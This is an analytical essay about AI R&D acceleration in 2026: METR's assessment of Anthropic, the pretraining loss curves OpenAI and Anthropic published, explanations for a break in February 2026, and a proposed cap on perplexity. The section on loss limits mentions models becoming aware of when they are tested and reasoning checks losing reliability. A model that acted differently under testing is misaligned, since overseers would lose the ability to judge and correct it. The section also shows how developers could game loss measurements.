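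Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the confidential details might help competitors progress faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The case for a doubling may therefore be stronger than the public figures suggest, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

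In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Redwood Research's figures can illustrate this. Suppose computing power normally grows 3.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 4.5-fold, for a combined gain of about 16-fold. Twice that pace is 16-fold every six months, or about 250-fold a year. If computing power still grows only 3.5-fold, algorithms have to improve 71-fold, which means progress in algorithms is 2.8 times as fast as before.

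Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms. Without more experiments, progress rises only with the square root of labor, so researchers must be working 2.8<sup>2</sup>, or about 8, times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is around 10, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. If the calculation starts from METR's lower estimate of 1.4 instead of 2, researchers would need to be only 3 times as fast.

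Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the acceleration could reinforce itself and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the result surprised several forecasters, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

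But one doubling does not mean that a second will follow. AI could make researchers ten times as fast and then provide no further speedup. Progress would jump and later slow again as ideas became harder to find, unless the return to research was high enough to offset this. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

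## The loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic, November and December 2026

AI developers rarely publish the pretraining losses of their best models, because competitors can use the figures to judge how far ahead or behind they are. OpenAI published its losses on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Outsiders could then compare how well successive models predict text with how well they do on tests. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026 than in the three years before, but its models' test scores had started improving faster earlier, while the loss was almost flat.

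### OpenAI's measurements

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that AI progress rests on compression. He thinks the separate techniques for each ability, which can make modern AI look like ordinary software, mostly "harness" intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. On this view, understanding how AI is advancing means tracking how fast the compressors improve. The Hutter Prize rests on much the same idea, but Pachocki could support it with losses from some of the world's most capable models.

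OpenAI measured the loss of its base models, before any post-training, on held-out code from its own codebase. Private code is a good test because it shouldn't appear in training data from the web. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures. The perplexities below are calculated from the losses, assuming the usual unit of nats per token.

| Model | Log-perplexity (loss) | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki connects with this level |
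|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | |
| Best models of 2026 | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | |
| One of these models | 0.76 | 2.14 | Began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | "Further transformative capabilities" |

If both models split text into tokens the same way, the one with a loss of 0.76 would compress OpenAI's code to a file about 16% smaller than GPT-4 would. The typical probability it gives to the correct next token is 47%, compared with 40% for GPT-4. These differences look small compared with the difference in what the models can do.

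Pachocki wrote that he doesn't know what the next transformative capabilities will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. Yudkowsky, in a comment on the chart, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He had made much the same point to Christiano in 2021, and five more years of data have not weakened it. One can extrapolate a loss curve, but has to wait to see which abilities appear at each loss.

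The overfeed.news post also says that OpenAI could conceivably see "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements as soon as 2027". The comparison is presumably to the recent run of results in mathematics. If AI systems produced the pretraining advances, that would be the feedback loop that Good and Solomonoff described.

### A break in February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had reported the losses of 13 models. Cotra and colleagues plotted them by release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving an unreleased internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

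Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.80 would take five years at the old, slower rate and eight and a half months at the new, faster one. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70, the top of Pachocki's window, would take almost three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

The sevenfold figure is uncertain because only a few models came after the break. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even a factor of four would be a large change.

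The slow line also partly reflects which models OpenAI chose to sell. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, nearly three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. In between, OpenAI went back to models with a higher loss, probably because large models cost more to run. A plot of only the lowest loss reached by each date would show faster progress before 2026 and a smaller break.

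Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the chart as confirmation from a closed lab that pretraining is still getting better. That is right about 2026, but people had reason to think in 2025 that pretraining had stalled, at least for OpenAI's main models.

A change of tokenizer may also distort the comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split text with one tokenizer and GPT-4o with a newer one, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. If the newer tokenizer turned the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that needed as many bits as GPT-4 for the whole file would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91, and would seem worse. An uncorrected switch could therefore hide real progress between 2023 and 2025, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

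### Why the loss might have fallen faster

The explanation that matters most for takeoff is that AI now does much of the research. METR had just attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, and OpenAI's researchers use similar agents. But Pachocki says an avalanche of fundamental pretraining advances might come in 2027. That suggests AI had not produced one in 2026, although it may well have sped up the ordinary work of writing code and running experiments.

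gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a duller explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its researchers kept finding improvements in the meantime, and its stock of chips kept growing. Around March 2026 the company finished a model with the code name Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra followed some five or six months after that by gw's estimate, which leaves enough time for another very large training run, since outsiders think these take three or four months. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat.

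A rough calculation shows that a backlog could be large enough to explain the steeper slope. After GPT-4 in March 2023, the loss fell by an average of 0.043 a year, reaching 0.76 about three and a half years later. Suppose OpenAI's research advanced steadily at that rate, but two years of it reached no model until February 2026. Over the following nine months, the loss would then fall by 0.086 from the backlog and 0.032 from new work, a total of 0.118. That is 0.157 a year, almost exactly what Cotra and colleagues measured. The figures match partly because the 0.043 comes from the same curve. Still, the slope could change sevenfold without anyone doing research faster.

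Larger training runs could also account for much of the fall. How much larger they would have to be depends on the lowest loss any model could reach on this code, which nobody knows. The next table assumes that the reducible loss falls with computing power as in Epoch AI's corrected version of the Chinchilla formula, and it counts better training methods as extra computing power. The formula was fitted to other text and much smaller models, so the results are only a guide.

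| Assumed lowest possible loss | Increase in computing power from 0.91 to 0.76 | Further increase from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 13-fold | 6-fold |
| 0.6 | 39-fold | 24-fold |

If the floor is 0.3 or 0.5, three years of growth in chip spending might be enough to explain the increase, with little help from better methods. With a floor of 0.6, the increase is much harder to explain by spending alone, and the next step would be harder still.

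It is also possible that the models have improved mainly at code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* discusses an objection by Ord, who pointed out that OpenAI measures loss on code and that the training of recent models focuses more on code. A model trained on more programs will predict programs better, even if it has learned nothing new about chemistry or law. In that case the curve would mostly reflect a change in OpenAI's training data.

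Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Random error is probably too small to be the cause. If losses on single tokens typically vary by 2 nats, a sample of 100,000 independent tokens would give an average accurate to about 0.006, and the fall from GPT-4's level is 0.15. Tokens from one program aren't independent, so the real margin of error would be wider, but every model is tested on the same code, which cancels much of the noise.

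Bias in the held-out code would be more serious. If AI wrote some of the code, for example, newer models might predict it well because they resemble the model that wrote it. A small sample from one company's codebase may also be unusual in ways that favor some models.

Several of these explanations could be true together. More data could separate them, and they also lead to different expectations for 2027.

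| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What the loss should do next |
|---|---|---|
| AI does much of the research | A record of which pretraining improvements came from AI agents | Keep falling fast, or faster |
| Delayed improvements arrived together | Improvements that OpenAI found in 2024 or 2025 but first used in a large model in 2026 | Fall more slowly once the backlog is gone |
| Larger training runs | Much more computing power behind each model since February | Follow spending on chips |
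| More code in training | A much smaller break on ordinary prose | Depend on the kind of text |
| Measurement error | No break on a larger sample from other sources | Nothing in particular |

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's reply provides a partial test. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's pretraining losses in return. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was first author on the 2020 scaling-law paper.

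Anthropic's losses can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because the two companies used different data and split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word. Two models might each need 10 nats to encode the same line of code. If one splits the line into 10 tokens and the other into 13, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77. In OpenAI's table, the first model would rank below GPT-3.5 and the second close to the model that made discoveries in mathematics.

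The shapes of the curves are easier to compare than their heights. In an update to its November analysis, METR wrote that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

This fits gw's account quite well. A company that never stalled has no backlog to clear, so its curve should bend less. But if Anthropic's loss did start falling faster, something other than catching up must have contributed, possibly larger training runs or help from AI. Together, the two curves make it likely that OpenAI's sevenfold figure overstates how much research has accelerated, but they don't show whether the acceleration left after subtracting catch-up is large or close to zero.

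Kaplan doubts that loss captures enough of what matters. He calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant. His main evidence, which Techkoll quotes, is that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index and left loss almost unchanged.

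OpenAI's models show the same pattern. Unlike GPT-4, GPT-5.2 could reliably carry out a long programming task, yet their base models predict code about equally well. Mowshowitz concludes that, GPT-4.5 aside, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

This counts against Pachocki's claim that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through progress on compression. He could answer that post-training only draws out what the base model has already learned, so GPT-4's base model had much of GPT-5.2's ability in 2023 and nobody yet knew how to use it. Reinforcement learning does work badly on a weak base model, which supports this answer. But when a computer can check the answers, reinforcement learning can also add knowledge that was never in the text, as AlphaZero's training did for chess. Even if all the ability was there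 from the start, a forecaster watching the loss would not have seen it become usable.

### Two breaks at different times

If falling loss drove test scores, the two should speed up together. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running comment thread begun in 2024, compares the companies' records on the Epoch index. The best score from any company began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and OpenAI's models accounted for that change. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in this way until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast.

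For OpenAI, the dates look like this.

| Period | Pretraining loss | Scores on the Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | Almost flat | Rising steadily |
| Late 2024 to the end of 2025 | Almost flat, except for GPT-4.5 | Rising about twice as fast |
| From February 2026 | Falling four to ten times as fast | No new break |

nostalgebraist draws a conclusion about Anthropic from this. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount, and the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. So the doubling that METR found at Anthropic might be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which simply reached Anthropic a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents were not good enough then. This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation, although METR had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not. Two similar bends in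 two noisy curves can also have different causes.

METR researchers have tried to explain why OpenAI's loss shows a break in 2026 that appears in neither Epoch's index nor METR's own, the MCI. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich expected some sign of the break in the indices, since they think a base model's loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence. In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes, they suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while it works on a problem. A model that makes good use of 100,000 tokens of reasoning can beat one that loses track of the problem after 1,000, even if both have the same loss. Pachocki also accepts that written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. Models can use output tokens flexibly on both indices, so this skill raises a model's score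 but is not reflected in its loss.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that better pretraining added 2 points a year to an index before 2026 and better use of output tokens added 13. If pretraining then added 10 points a year and better use of output tokens added 5, the index would still rise by 15 points a year, so it wouldn't show that pretraining's contribution had grown fivefold.

The idea is weakest on timing, because it requires progress on output tokens to slow down just as progress on loss speeds up. That need not be a coincidence, since a developer has limited chips and researchers and will move them to whatever is bringing the largest gains. But the same pattern would appear if loss on OpenAI's code had little to do with the abilities that the indices test, or if the scores were too noisy to reveal a modest change. The three researchers offer their idea only as a possible explanation,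 and METR's notes get less review than its reports.

The lack of a break in the index is evidence against a further acceleration in 2026, but not evidence that progress is slow, because an index can rise fast without a break. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

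### Ability at a fixed loss

Ivanov measured how much models improve for reasons other than a lower loss. He couldn't use OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for this because outsiders can't run their base models, so he used open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. He collected every open-weight reasoning model that had a score on the Epoch index and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for his machine. This left 19 models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026.

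He measured each base model's loss on text written after all the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a formula of the form

score = constant + a × loss + b × release date.

The coefficient *b* estimates how much higher a model scores than one with the same loss released a year earlier. It was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

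By this estimate, about half of the recent progress in open models would have happened without any improvement in compression. The other half came with a lower loss, a considerably larger share than OpenAI's record between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would suggest. Loss is therefore informative about ability, but someone who tracked only the loss would miss much of the progress.

The estimate comes from a small sample of 19 models over 18 months. When Ivanov changed the analysis drastically, for example by using models from a single developer, the result moved noticeably, though 52% always stayed within the margin of error. Release date also reflects everything that changed over time, including better post-training, closer tuning to the benchmarks, and perhaps training on the output of stronger closed models. A company at the frontier has no stronger models whose output it can train on. Ivanov is unsure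 whether the result applies to closed models.

He also used the data to examine Ord's objection about code. He computed losses on three mixtures of text, made up of web pages, code and miscellaneous material. The three losses were strongly correlated, and the headline result hardly depended on which he used. Ivanov takes this to mean that OpenAI's choice of code doesn't matter much. The result supports using code to compare open models, but it only partly answers Ord. OpenAI could still have changed its training data in early 2026 in a way that helped with code more than with anything else, and only its models' losses on other text could rule that out.

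### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki published the figures partly to support a proposal that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI met a concrete milestone. One example he gives is a successor to the current practice of checking a model's written reasoning. He expects such checks to become less reliable as the loss falls, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested.

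The best argument for limiting loss is that it counts every improvement in pretraining. If a company found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the chips, a limit on loss would still restrain it, but a limit on computing power would not. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, made this case because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of computing power. Loss also works the same way as a measure whether people or AI systems do the research. Cotra called it a natural metric to set limits around.

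If Ivanov's estimate carried over to the leading companies, freezing the loss would at most halve the speed of progress. He points out that this might still be worth doing, and might even be the right amount of slowing. But his estimate comes from a period when developers were also free to improve pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold under a cap, when post-training and longer reasoning would be the only ways left to improve a model. Developers would probably move their staff and chips to those methods, and progress at a fixed loss could speed up.

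A limit would also give developers a reason to make the loss look worse than it is. Ivanov's example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it can otherwise be arbitrarily capable. That trick would be obvious, but subtler ones exist. A developer could blend a model's predictions with 10% random guessing, then remove the blend after the test. This raises the loss by up to 0.105 nats, enough to make a model at 0.70 look like one at 0.80. Davidmanheim thinks a base model's loss is still harder to game than most measures, as long as nobody is sabotaging it on purpose.

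The published losses don't have this problem as evidence about past progress. While those models were in training, OpenAI and Anthropic gained nothing from a high loss and were trying hard to lower it. The differences between tokenizers can also be corrected for. In reply to Davidmanheim's complaint, OpenAI employees said that they had not proposed a specific rule and that adjusting for tokens wasn't hard.

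In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a limit on finished models does not stop research, so better training methods would accumulate while the limit was in force. Better measurement can't solve this problem. Stein-Perlman prefers limits on computing power, or a delay before companies may use new models. If gw is right about OpenAI, something similar has already happened there by accident. Improvements went unused for two years, and then loss fell steeply within months.
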